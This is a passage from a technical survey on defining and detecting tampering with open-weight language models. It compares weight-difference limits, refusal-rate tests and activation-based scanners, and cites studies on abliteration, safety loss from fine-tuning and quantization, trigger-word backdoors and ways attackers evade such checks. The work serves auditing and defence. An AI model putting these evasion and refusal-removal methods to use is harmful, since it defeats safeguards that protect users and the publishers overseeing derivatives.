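A rank limit also misclassifies both models. The 4-bit copy fails because rounding errors have no low-rank pattern, so its difference from the original has full rank, while the abliterated model passes because its change has a rank of one. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compares several newer ways to remove refusals. Those that remove one or more refusal directions make changes of rank one to six, and an optimisation-based method that is now the default in Heretic uses rank 50. A limit of 16 would block the rank-50 edit, but some legitimate adapters have a rank of 64, and a limit that allowed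 those would also allow the edit.

### What measurements show

*Cleave* (Huang, Huang et al., 2026) measured how far the weights of 44 public models had moved from their originals, as a percentage of the original norm. Of the 23 abliterated models, 14 had moved by 1.8% to 3.1%. This is slightly more than the estimate, perhaps because the matrices write more strongly along the refusal direction than along most others. In the three that had moved furthest, by 23% to 145%, the editor had also rescaled the weights.

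The 21 harmless models had moved by between 0.2% and 127%. A limit of 12% would have accepted 19 of the 23 abliterated models (83%) and 16 of the 21 harmless ones (76%). Distance scored 0.57 at telling the two groups apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The spectral norm of Δ, which measures its greatest effect in any single direction, does better on the two clearest test cases. For a random-looking 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, rounding to 4 bits gives a spectral norm of about 0.4% of the matrix's ordinary norm, while abliteration gives 1.6%. A limit of 1% would accept the 4-bit copy and reject the abliterated one. Detectors based on the spectrum of the weight difference, such as Hurtado's, use the same contrast. But a strong, harmless adapter could also exceed 1%, and an attacker who trains the refusals away can stay well below it.

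In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested how little an attacker needs to move the weights. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 500 harmful examples while penalising any distance from the original model. Between the 60th and 600th training steps, the share of harmful replies to a set of malicious requests rose from 8% to 73%, while the distance hardly changed (0.90 to 0.88). Harmless fine-tuning on 500 sentiment-classification examples moved the weights farther, by more than 2.

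The comparison is uneven because the harmless run had no penalty on distance. The same difference would exist in practice, since an attacker has a reason to add the penalty and an honest developer usually doesn't. The distances are also tiny. If a typical weight is around 0.01, a model with eight billion weights has a norm of roughly 900, so a distance of 0.9 would be about 0.1 per cent of the norm. This assumes that Lu and colleagues measured distance over the full weights rather than over the adapter they trained.

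They also tried an extremely tight limit on shape, using rank-one adapters, *BA*, in which they fixed the row *A* at random and trained only the column *B*. In all eight trials, each with a different random row, more than 65% of the replies to malicious requests became harmful. The eight weight changes were almost at right angles to one another, so a verifier who banned the direction used in one attack would leave a great many others open. Letting the verifier choose the adapter's row at random would not have prevented these attacks either.

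### How concentrated safety is in the weights

If refusals depended on a small, known set of weights, a specification could forbid changes to those and be lenient about the rest. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for such a set in Meta's Llama 2 chat models. They scored each weight's importance for refusing harmful requests and for ordinary tasks, then picked out those that mattered for refusals but not for the tasks.

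Zeroing less than 3% of the weights made the smaller model comply with nearly all harmful requests, while its accuracy on ordinary tasks, 58% before the edit, stayed above 50%. A sparsity limit would have to be well under 3% to exclude such edits, and almost no useful fine-tune would satisfy it. A low-rank version of the edit, which removed six carefully chosen directions from each matrix, made the model comply with 71% of plain harmful requests and left its accuracy at 58%.

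Wei and colleagues then tested whether freezing the weights that mattered most for refusals would preserve safety while the rest were fine-tuned on ordinary instructions. With nothing frozen, 100 of these harmless examples raised compliance with harmful requests to 94%, and compliance still reached 89% with two thirds of the model's weights frozen. They suggest that training creates new routes around the original safety mechanism.

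Later research has also found that refusals depend on small parts of a model. *SafeEvo* (2026) took three models that had not yet had safety training and extracted "refusal circuits" containing under 1% of their parameters. The full models refused 15% to 48% of harmful queries, while the circuits alone refused all of them. Disabling the circuits harmed safety more than disabling randomly chosen components.

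*Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) copied weights from safety-trained models into matching base models without safety training. Copying the MLP matrices transferred at least 2.7 times as much refusal as copying the attention matrices. This suggests that a policy like the one for GPT-2, with a strict rank limit on attention and only a norm limit on the MLP matrices, would be loosest where refusals are most vulnerable. The effects of copying separate blocks were also not additive. In five of six sequences of tests, copying more safety-trained blocks sometimes reduced refusals. Limits on individual blocks therefore can't easily guarantee anything about the whole model.

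*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) disputes the idea that any set of directions in the weights is specific to safety. It compared useful and harmful fine-tuning with the directions along which safety training had moved the model. Neither kind of fine-tuning was more concentrated in those directions than the other, and keeping only the part of each change along those directions increased both useful skills and harmfulness. This is compatible with the other findings, because damaging a small part of the weights can be enough to break refusals even if the model also uses that part for other things.

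A more promising limit would count a change more heavily in directions to which safety is sensitive. If δ is now the whole change written as one long list of numbers, the limit could take the form

λ₁(*v*₁ᵀδ)² + λ₂(*v*₂ᵀδ)² + … ≤ ε²,

where each *vᵢ* is a direction and λᵢ measures how sensitive safety is to movement along it. An ordinary norm limit sets every λᵢ to 1.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) tested a related measure, which scores how much of a fine-tune's change lies in the most sensitive directions. Across seven datasets, the score separated dangerous from safe full fine-tuning. Some of the dangerous datasets looked harmless but damaged safety about as much as openly harmful ones, so the measure might catch a fine-tune like the retailer's. It was less reliable for LoRA, a method many people use to fine-tune. An attacker could also train the model to keep the score low,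 and Lu and colleagues' random adapters suggest there are many directions to try.

### Verdicts on the six copies

Suppose the rank limit is 16, the sparsity limit is 3% of the weights, and the norm limit is 12% for each matrix, which is just enough to accept the 4-bit copy. Suppose also that the retailer, the school supplier, the hospital and the makers of the merge's two parents all used rank-16 adapters on most of the matrices and moved the weights by a few per cent.

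| Copy | Norm limit | Rank limit | Sparsity limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist's 4-bit copy | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| Retailer's fine-tune | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Abliterated model | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Developer's merge | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| School's stricter model | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Hospital's model | Accept | Accept | Reject |

A rule that accepts copies for meeting some combination of these limits cannot accept the 4-bit copy and reject the abliterated model. The 4-bit copy meets only the norm limit, and the abliterated model meets both that limit and the rank limit.

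A weight change Δ and its opposite, −Δ, have the same norm, the same rank and the same number of non-zero entries. Any of these limits that permits an edit to strengthen refusals in the school's model, such as the one in *Turning the Spell Around* (2025), therefore also permits the opposite edit.

### What the limits can still establish

Limits on the weight difference are well suited to checking whether a fine-tuner has kept to an agreement. Suppose the hospital's agreement with the publisher allows only a rank-8 adapter on the attention matrices. The hospital could prove that it kept to this without showing anyone weights trained on patient records. The agreement could also set a limit of zero for some blocks, and the hospital could then prove that it had not changed them. The proof covers only the model that the hospital committed to, so a user would still need evidence that the hospital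 is running that model.

Distance is also good evidence of ancestry. If two unrelated matrices have the same norm, the distance between them is usually about √2 times that norm, or 141%, so a model only 5% away from a release is almost certainly descended from it. A hub could use this to check an uploader's declared parent, and a company could use it to check that nobody has swapped in an entirely different model. However, heavy training can move a real descendant close to 141%, as with the harmless model that had moved by 127%. An uploader trying to hide a model's origin can also reorder its internal units, which greatly increases the distance without changing the model's outputs. The test is therefore better at confirming a declared parent than at finding a hidden one.

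## Tampering as loss of safe behaviour

No limit on how much the weights may change can permit an ordinary 4-bit copy while ruling out an abliterated model. A functional definition is based on behaviour instead of weights. Under this definition, a derivative has been tampered with if it helps with harmful requests noticeably more often than the reference model does.

Let *c*(*W*) be the compliance rate, which is the share of a fixed set of harmful requests that a model with weights *W* helps with. A derivative *W* of the reference model *W*₀ is tampered with if and only if

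*c*(*W*) − *c*(*W*₀) > *m*,

where *m* is the margin. The admissible set therefore contains every model that complies at most *m* more often than the original, including models that have nothing to do with it. A company that wants to know which model it has installed would still need evidence of ancestry.

Because the margin is relative, derivatives of unsafe originals pass easily. Removing the remaining refusals from the Mistral release that already complied with 95% of Messenger's harmful requests could raise its compliance rate by only five points, so the result would pass under a five-point margin. A specification can prevent this by adding a fixed ceiling on *c*(*W*).

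### What has to be fixed before the rate means anything

The compliance rate depends on much more than the weights, including the choice of prompts. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small chat models with their 4-bit copies in two tests. The first used 562 harmful requests and supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply for the model to continue. The second used 400 jailbreak prompts, which are requests worded to get around refusals, and let the model begin its own reply. The 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied exactly as often as the original in the first test and 10.3 percentage points less often in the second. The 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B complied 6.2 points more often than the original in the first test and 2.3 points less often in the second.

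A person or a model must also judge whether each reply complies. The +6.2 points for Qwen came from a language model acting as judge. Llama Guard, a classifier that labels unsafe text, gave +11.0 points, and Kaya's own labels gave +19.4, with wide uncertainty. With a margin of ten points, the same file would pass under the language model judge and fail under the other two. Much of the disagreement concerned replies that the test had cut off after 128 tokens. The language model judge tended to look for harmful content that the reply already contained, while Kaya also counted replies that had clearly begun to deliver it. The maximum reply length is therefore part of the definition too.

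Many studies use a cheaper judge, a list of phrases such as "I cannot". Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, checked one such list against human labels and found that it caught only a third of the refusals. The sample deliberately included known failures, but even without them the list caught only 60%. One family of models typed its refusals with a curly apostrophe that the list didn't contain. Abbas and colleagues separate the two sources of a measured change:

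measured change = true change + change in the judge's error.

If the judge errs equally often on both models, its errors can shrink the difference between them but can't create or reverse one. But if a modification alters the style of the replies, the judge may err more often on one model than on the other. After the list was corrected, the measured refusal rate fell by 4.7 points across eight small models quantized to 4 bits. Harmful compliance rose by an estimated 2.6 points after calibration to human labels, so the verdict under a three-point margin depends on which measure is used.

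The choice of judge can even change which of two copies is rated more harmful. In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) quantized Llama-3-8B to 4 bits and, separately, added random noise to its weights. A classifier from the HarmBench test suite labelled replies harmful for 21.0% of requests to the quantized copy and 16.7% of requests to the copy with the most noise. Llama Guard's figures were 18.3% for the quantized copy and 22.3% for the noisy one.

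The sampling settings matter too, because a higher temperature makes unlikely words more common. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 0.3% of harmful requests in the standard test and 29.8% at a temperature of 0.95. The system prompt, the standing instructions placed before the user's message, has a smaller effect. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), the unmodified GPT-3.5 Turbo gave replies rated most harmful to between 1.8% and 5.5% of the same requests, depending on the system prompt.

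Even the software that runs the model can change its replies. Abbas and colleagues found that, with a popular 8-bit method, a model's answers depended on which other requests the computer was processing in the same batch. Some programs also save memory by rounding the intermediate results that a model stores while it writes, without changing the weights. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports that this rounding made refusals collapse at 6 bits in a Qwen model, but only at 2 bits in Llama and Gemma models. The specification should therefore name the software and settings, and an auditor should use them to run both the reference model and the derivative.

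### How many prompts a verdict needs

Suppose the original complies with 2% of harmful requests and a derivative with 5%. An auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting this change and at most a 5% chance of flagging a copy whose rate has not risen. If the auditor draws separate random prompts for each model, each model needs about

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

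prompts, where *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the two compliance rates. The numbers *z*₁ = 1.645 and *z*₂ = 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. This gives

*n* = 6.18 × (0.0196 + 0.0475) / 0.0009 ≈ 461.

With 330 prompts, the number Qi and colleagues used, the auditor would miss this change about one time in three.

Sending the same prompts to both models is usually better. Only the prompts on which the two verdicts differ are then informative, and McNemar's test checks whether these split evenly between the models. If the derivative complies with everything the original did and with another 3% of the prompts, about 220 prompts are enough. Using the same prompts no longer reduces the number needed if the two models mostly comply with different requests.

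Kaya found that 8-bit copies received a different verdict from the original on 3% to 10% of prompts, although the overall rates didn't change significantly. A rule against answering any request the original refused would therefore rule out nearly every 8-bit copy.

Detecting a change is also easier than deciding whether it exceeds the margin. Suppose the margin is three points and the original complies with 2% of requests, so the limit is 5%. If each model is tested on a separate sample of prompts, an auditor needs about 270 prompts per model for an 80% chance of showing that a derivative that also complies with 2% is below the limit. For a derivative at 4%, only one point below the limit, the auditor needs about 3,600. Many tests of such borderline models will be inconclusive, so the specification needs a rule for inconclusive results. A hosting platform might accept these models and reject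 only those that clearly exceed the limit, while a hospital might require clear evidence that a model is below it.

An average can also hide damage. A derivative that newly refuses twenty mild requests and newly answers twenty dangerous ones has the same compliance rate as before. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) proposes a fine-tuning constraint that could serve as an alternative definition. It limits the fraction of safety prompts on which the model is worse than the reference by more than a set amount. This would catch the twenty dangerous answers, but the auditor would have to set the limit on that fraction above the rate of ordinary flips that Kaya measured.

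### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Qi and colleagues provided the best-known evidence that harmless training can cross such a line. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo on public collections of ordinary instructions, and tested the models before and after with 330 harmful requests in eleven categories. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of replies that scored 5. One pass through the Alpaca collection raised Llama's rate from 0.3% to 16.1% and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 5.5% to 31.8%. A second collection, Dolly, had slightly smaller effects.

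Those models are now old, but newer ones can lose more of their safe behaviour. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on 100 Alpaca examples. Its rate of compliance with harmful requests rose from 6.2% to 75.4% when they trained all the weights, but fell to 2.4% when they used a LoRA adapter. With 5,000 examples, the rate reached 44.8% even with the adapter. Qwen2.5-7B also lost most of its refusals when they trained all its weights on 100 examples, but with an adapter its compliance rate was only 9% after 5,000.

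The full training went through the examples five times and lowered the Llama model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 69% to 55%. A retailer that checked its chatbot's general knowledge would probably notice the drop. The adapter trained on 5,000 examples is more worrying, because it caused most of the damage to refusals while lowering the MMLU score by only about three points.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, examined 150 fine-tuned copies of two small models and found a substantial loss of safety for every combination of model and dataset. The size of the loss depended partly on the random seed. In the most extreme case, five runs that differed only in their seed scored between 0.73 and 0.82, so testing one run gives only a rough estimate of how the next will behave. The researchers also trained one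 model on its own answers to the training questions. This reduced safety far less, which suggests that the unfamiliar content or format of the data causes most of the loss.

Other results are more reassuring. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues used adapters to train four models on five harmless tasks. Safety usually worsened during the first two passes through the data and then recovered. By the fifth pass, when task accuracy was generally highest, the two 8-billion-weight models were about as safe as before training, one Qwen model was safer, and the smallest model was less safe on average.

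The paper also reports false alarms. Models trained to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter began answering harmful requests the same way, and Llama Guard marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. An auditor who relied on Llama Guard would therefore reject these models as dangerous when their replies were only useless.

### Quantization by method and bit width

Chen and colleagues tested four quantization methods at 8 and 4 bits. AWQ uses sample text to choose the rounded values but does not train the model. The other three, AQLM, LLM-QAT and QLoRA, include some fine-tuning, for which the researchers used ten harmless conversations. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with.

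| Method | Original | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ, tested at high temperature | 29.8 | 39.1 | 42.4 |
| AQLM | 0.3 | 17.1 | 18.5 |
| LLM-QAT | 0.3 | 15.1 | 16.9 |
| QLoRA | 0.3 | 41.7 | 42.3 |

For the three methods that involve training, going from 8 bits to 4 raised compliance by less than two points, so most of the damage must have another cause, probably the fine-tuning. When Chen and colleagues replaced the harmless conversations with harmful ones, compliance at 4 bits rose to between 71% and 85%. Only the AWQ result isolates the effect of quantization. Compliance there rose by 12.6 points at 4 bits, under sampling settings that had already weakened the original model.

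Later studies of quantization without training have produced conflicting results. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) found that AWQ reduced Gemma-7B's rate of unsafe answers from 6.9% to 6.2%, whereas Chen and colleagues had measured a rise from 9.4% to 17.9% for the same model at 4 bits. The two studies used different prompts.

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared quantization formats across six models. With the usual GGUF recipes, the refusal rate changed by at most 2.7 points at precisions from 8 bits down to 4, 8.2 points at 3 bits, and 16.4 points at 2 bits. But AWQ and GPTQ, which both use sample text, changed it by as much as 57 and 51 points respectively at 4 bits. In nine of the quantized copies, the text quality score held steady or improved while the refusal rate fell by at least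 12 points.

Kaya's experiments help explain why these results are so inconsistent. Kaya added random errors as large as those from rounding to six copies each of a Qwen and a Llama model, and compliance hardly changed on average (+0.4 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama). Reversing the sign of the actual rounding errors appeared to reverse their effect. The direction of the change therefore depends on the exact pattern of rounding, which differs between recipes. For the same Llama model, AWQ changed compliance by one point in Kaya's test, while Kadadekar measured a 23-point fall in refusals with a different AWQ copy and different prompts.

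### Whether an operation can be benign

These results make it hard to call fine-tuning or 4-bit quantization benign in itself. Guo and colleagues trained the same model on the same 100 harmless examples and got a compliance rate of 75.4% with one training method and 2.4% with another. Under a three-point margin, the first model would fail and the second would pass. When a modification is described this broadly, it can be judged benign only by its effect on the resulting model.

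Researchers usually call fine-tuning "benign" when the training data contains nothing harmful, but its purpose may still be harmful. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes earlier work that selected innocent examples because they resembled harmful data, and found that training on them weakened safety. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) did something similar with harmless recordings and raised the jailbreak success rate from single digits to as much as 87%.

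The exception is an operation so precisely specified that it has only one possible result, like the fully documented conversions that Liu and Tsai reproduced. A publisher could test the resulting file and then call the conversion benign, because the operation and the original model together identify that file. The verdict would not apply to another model, or to the same model converted with a different recipe.

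### The case for judging behaviour alone

A modification is dangerous because of its outcome, so one could define tampering by behaviour alone.

1. The purpose of the check is to prevent harm that the model's safety training would have prevented.
2. A model causes such harm only through its replies.
3. Two models that give the same replies are therefore equally dangerous, whatever their weights.
4. A well-chosen test can measure how often a model's replies help with harmful requests.
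5. The definition should therefore depend only on the results of such a test.

The first premise suits a regulator better than it suits a publisher protecting its reputation. It also leaves out intent, which makes no difference to a fraud victim but would matter if a platform banned uploaders based on a finding of tampering.

The fourth premise is the weakest in practice, because tests cover few harms. Qi and colleagues found that training on harmless data damaged safe behaviour much more in some categories than in others, with malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning among the most vulnerable. A test with few prompts about fraud could miss most of the damage. Kadadekar's tests left out privacy leaks, long conversations and languages other than English, as tests commonly do.

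A model can also comply with a harmful request without producing harmful content. In an example from Fraser and colleagues, a small Llama model agreed to write hate speech but produced something essentially harmless, and the test's official judge still counted this as compliance. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that measures of refusal and of harmfulness can lead to different conclusions about the same models. A judge that assesses the content of replies is better for measuring harm, but the auditor then has to decide whether a useless bomb recipe counts as safe. A later fine-tune might make the same model more competent without making it any more willing to comply.

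Some lost refusals are improvements. Kaya used XSTest, which includes 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. The original Qwen2.5-3B fully or partly refused 26% of them. Its 4-bit copy refused about six percentage points fewer, though the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. If an auditor's "harmful" prompts include questions that the original should have answered, the definition penalises a derivative for fixing the mistake. The prompt set therefore needs to contain only requests that the specification's author wants the model to refuse.

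The inequality also doesn't measure added refusals of harmless requests. Kaya's 4-bit Llama complied with fewer jailbreaks, but its refusal rate on harmless requests written in the same style rose by 5.7 percentage points. A second limit, on the increase in these refusals, would account for this. It would also stop a model that refuses everything from getting a perfect score.

### What tests of a model's replies cannot rule out

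The third premise fails if somebody will modify the model again. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved that two models can give identical replies to every possible prompt and still behave very differently after the same small update.

They define a model as aligned if it never produces any of a set of forbidden replies, and as robustly aligned if this remains true after one training step of any size on a given dataset. The proof uses two neighbouring matrices that compute *W*₂*W*₁*x*. For any invertible matrix *A*, the replacements

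*W*₁′ = *AW*₁ and *W*₂′ = *W*₂*A*⁻¹

give exactly the same output, because *A*⁻¹ and *A* cancel. However, they respond differently to training.

An example with single numbers shows why. For an input of 1, the output is 1 both when *w*₁ = *w*₂ = 1 and when *w*₁ = 10 and *w*₂ = 0.1. No test of the outputs before an update could distinguish the two pairs. A training step that lowers the output changes each weight in proportion to the other weight. With a step of 0.01, the first pair becomes 0.99 and 0.99, and the output falls to about 0.98. In the second pair, *w*₂ falls by 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, reaching zero, so the output becomes 0.

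Bakman and colleagues show that a suitable *A* can make a network produce a forbidden reply of the attacker's choice after one training step on harmless data. So even unlimited testing of the network's replies before that step can't establish that it is robustly aligned. The number of forbidden replies hidden this way can grow in proportion to the number of spare parameters. Bakman and colleagues also trained language models that passed standard safety tests but became misaligned after a single update on harmless data.

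The theorem assumes a network with enough spare parameters and some mild technical conditions. It proves that such models exist but doesn't imply that ordinary training produces them. It applies only to auditors who can see a model's replies but not its weights. Someone with the weights can fine-tune a copy on harmless data and retest it. This would catch some of these models, though nobody can try every possible update.

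The functional definition may classify the wrong party's model as tampered with. An attacker could upload a derivative that passes the test. A retailer might then fine-tune it lightly and lose the refusals, so the retailer's model would fail the test while the attacker's file would still pass.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves a different limit on behavioural testing. Its first construction adds a hidden check to a classifier. If part of an input is a valid digital signature on the rest, the classifier gives the attacker's chosen answer. Otherwise it answers as before. Without the attacker's private key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist and that the tester has realistic computing power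 and can only send inputs and read answers.

The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who reads all the weights. It works only for certain simple models with randomly chosen features, and it relies on the presumed difficulty of particular mathematical problems, including some about lattices. The attacker also has to train the model. An auditor who has trusted original weights for a language model is in a better position, because comparing them with the modified weights at least shows that something has changed.

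Even a crude backdoor can defeat a behavioural threshold. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply when a request included three secret words and to refuse otherwise. Its harmfulness rate on plain requests was 4.2%, compared with 1.8% for the original model. With the secret words, it was 63.3%. This model would pass a correctly run test that used plain requests and allowed an increase of three percentage points. It would count as tampered with if the definition covered behaviour on the worst possible prompt, but then no practical test could show that any model is acceptable.

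### Verdicts on the six copies

Suppose the specification uses a few hundred general harmful requests, the publisher's system prompt, a temperature of zero and a margin of three points. Judging by Sokhansanj's sample, the abliterated model falls far outside that margin. The merged model passes or fails on its own results, not its parents', so this specification handles it better than any of the weight limits did.

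The school's model passes because it refuses more requests. It might fail the additional limit on refusing harmless requests if it now refuses to tell pupils how a vaccine or a medieval siege engine works.

The hobbyist's 4-bit copy will probably pass if it uses one of the common GGUF recipes that Kadadekar tested, but it could fail if it uses AWQ or GPTQ. The hobbyist can't predict the result from the bit width. The same quantized file is often downloaded by many people, so one careful test could be enough for all of them.

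The retailer's model is a harder case. If the retailer trained an adapter on a hundred transcripts, the refusals may well have survived, but several thousand transcripts could have removed many of them. The model would then count as tampered with under the definition, although nobody tampered with it in the ordinary sense. This is still the right result for the retailer's customers, and it need not be harsh, because the retailer could repair the model and submit it again. Guo and colleagues brought compliance with harmful requests back to 0% with ten safety examples after training on 100 harmless ones, and with fifty after training on 5,000.

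Whether the hospital's model passes the test depends on the share of test prompts that are medical. Suppose the model now answers every clinical question that the original refused and otherwise behaves as before. If clinical questions make up 2% of the prompts, its compliance rises by at most two percentage points and it passes. If they make up 5%, it may fail. Neither result depends on whether the hospital's doctors should get these answers.

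The publisher could sign an agreement that exempts clinical questions for this derivative and apply the margin to everything else. Setting a separate margin for each category of harm would be more precise but would require many more prompts. Qi and colleagues had thirty per category, so a single changed reply moved a category's rate by 3.3 percentage points. Distinguishing a 2% rate from a 5% rate in each of their eleven categories, with separate samples, would take about 5,000 prompts per model. If the auditor allowed a 5% risk of a false alarm in each category and the results were independent, an unchanged model would fail at least one of the eleven tests 43% of the time.

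## Tampering as a change in the model's internal signs of refusal

An auditor who has the weights can examine a model's activations instead of testing its replies, which takes hundreds of prompts and a judge and can miss any harm the prompts leave out. In most safety-trained models, harmful and harmless requests produce activations in different regions, and the auditor can measure the distance and direction between them. Tampering can then be defined as a change that merges the two regions or rotates that direction.

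Let *g*(*W*) be the separation between the regions in a model with weights *W*, and let *u*(*W*) be its refusal direction, scaled to length one. A derivative *W* of the reference model *W*₀ is tampered with if and only if

*g*(*W*) < α*g*(*W*₀) or *u*(*W*)ᵀ*u*(*W*₀) < β,

where α and β are cutoffs. The product in the second condition is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. It is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles.

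### Computing the direction and the separation

Messenger computes both quantities from pairs of similarly worded prompts, one harmful and one harmless, such as a question about how to build an explosive device at home and one about how to build a birdhouse at home.

1. Run every prompt through the model and record the activation *h* at one layer, at the last token. In a typical model with eight billion weights, this is a list of 4,096 numbers.
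2. Subtract the average harmless activation from the average harmful one to get *u*, as for abliteration.
3. Project each activation onto *u*, which turns it into a single number, *u*ᵀ*h*.
4. Divide the gap between the two groups' average projections by their typical spread:

separation = (μ₊ − μ₋) / √((σ₊² + σ₋²)/2).

If the harmful prompts average 9 on this scale and the harmless ones 1, and each group has a standard deviation of 2, the separation is 4.

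There is good evidence that this direction affects what a model does. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* computed a candidate direction for each layer and each token after the instruction, then kept the one that worked best in trials. In 13 chat models, erasing this direction from the activations stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

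The direction depends little on which prompts the auditor chooses. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) recomputed it from 100 samples, each with 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts, and the average cosine with the direction from the full set was 0.96. The kinds of requests the auditor compares matter much more. The direction that separates harmless requests the model wrongly refuses from those it answers was almost at right angles to the usual one, with a cosine of about 0.1. The usual method therefore finds a direction specific to harmful requests rather than one for refusals in general.

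### Messenger's scanner

Messenger's scanner measures the separation for three concepts (harmful content, attempts to override the model's instructions, and requests it should refuse), using 16 pairs of prompts for each. It searches the layers between 40% and 80% of the model's depth and uses the one with the largest separation. A scan takes 10 to 40 seconds on a data-centre graphics card.

The first of its two tiers needs no reference model. A separation above 3.5 passes, one between 2.0 and 3.5 gets a warning, and anything lower is rated critical. The second tier compares the model with a stored record of the original and requires a cosine similarity above 0.8 and a change in separation of less than 20%.

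Messenger tested 14 models: seven ordinary chat models, two base models without safety training, two abliterated models and three "uncensored" fine-tunes. The first tier's cutoffs came from the same 14 models, so Messenger recalculated them 14 times, each time leaving out one model and then classifying it. This method classified ten of the 14 correctly, or 71%. With so few models, the true accuracy could plausibly be between about 42% and 92%.

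Two of the four errors are arguably faults in the labels. One is the official Mistral release that complied with 95% of harmful requests. The scanner correctly identified it as lacking strong safety training, based on its separation of 1.39, but nobody had modified it. This shows that the first tier tests for safety training rather than tampering.

The separation score is also imprecise. Messenger resampled the 16 pairs a thousand times for each model and concept to see how much the score depended on them. The typical 95% confidence interval was 3.4 wide, nearly as large as the passing score of 3.5, and 26 of the 42 intervals included the passing score. The scores tend to be too high because the scanner uses the same prompts to find the direction and measure the separation. One small Llama model scored 8.37, above the top of its confidence interval (3.64 to 7.95).

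Higher separation was only loosely associated with lower compliance on 20 harmful requests. The correlation was −0.546, so separation accounted for about 30% of the variation in compliance, and the rank correlation was not statistically significant. The unmodified Llama 3.1 8B passed with a separation of 5.67, despite 57% compliance in Messenger's test. Some of this mismatch may be measurement error, since the test identified refusals by phrases at the start of each reply, a method that can miss many refusals.

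Quantization hardly affected the score in an earlier test on Llama 3.1 8B. Storing the weights as 4-bit integers (INT4) changed the separation by at most 4.4%, from 5.67 to 5.42 for harmful content. This is far less than the uncertainty in a single score. The original and quantized models process the same prompts, so much of the error from the choice of prompts probably cancels out when they are compared, which is a good reason to compare a derivative with its original instead of using a fixed cutoff.

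### Four kinds of modification

Messenger sorts the modified models into four classes. The table gives one example of each, with the cosine measured at the layer the scanner selected.

| Class | Example | Separation | Cosine with the original direction | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training absent or removed | Dolphin 2.9 | 1.32 | 0.38 | 95% |
| Abliteration that collapses and rotates | Abliterated Llama 3.1 8B | 3.33, down from 5.67 | 0.55 | 93% |
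| Abliteration that mainly rotates | Abliterated Gemma 2 9B | 4.54, down from 4.66 | 0.83 | 100% |
| Fine-tuning that does neither | DarkIdol, from Llama 3.1 8B | 5.45, down from 5.67 | Largely unchanged | 97% |

The two abliterated models differ because their makers used different methods. Gemma 2 rescales each layer's output before adding it to the model's internal state, and the uploader of the abliterated version reported that the standard edit did not work well on it. The method used instead removed the refusals but left the two groups of activations almost as far apart as before.

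The Gemma model should pass the second tier under the published cutoffs, although Messenger says the tier catches it. At the selected layer, its cosine is 0.83, above the 0.8 cutoff, and its separation changed by about 15%, less than the permitted 20%. Messenger counts the model as a failure because its cosine fell below 0.8 in other layers, reaching 0.70 in one. A rule that rejected a model for a low cosine in any layer would catch it, but nobody seems to have measured how many ordinary fine-tunes that rule would also reject.

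DarkIdol is the more serious problem for the definition. This role-play model complied with nearly every harmful request, even though its activations look like those of a safe model, with a separation of at least 4.01 in every layer Messenger examined. Its makers have not published the training method, but Messenger suggests that the training changed how the last layers turn activations into words, which a scan of the middle layers would miss.

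### Monitoring the difference in the weights

A second source of evidence is the weight change itself. Any change Δ to a matrix can be written as a sum,

Δ = *s*₁*a*₁*b*₁ᵀ + *s*₂*a*₂*b*₂ᵀ + …,

in which each term is a column multiplied by a row, both of length one, and the sizes *s*₁ ≥ *s*₂ ≥ … show how much each term contributes. This is the singular value decomposition. For ordinary abliteration the sum has only one term, and its column *a*₁ is the refusal direction, up to sign. An auditor could therefore recover the direction by subtracting the weights, without running a single prompt.

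*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) applies this idea to monitoring a fine-tuned model while people use it. Its method, WeightWatch, takes the top 20 directions from each of two matrices in every layer. It records the range of cosines between these directions and the model's activations in normal conversations, then flags any input that produces a cosine outside that range.

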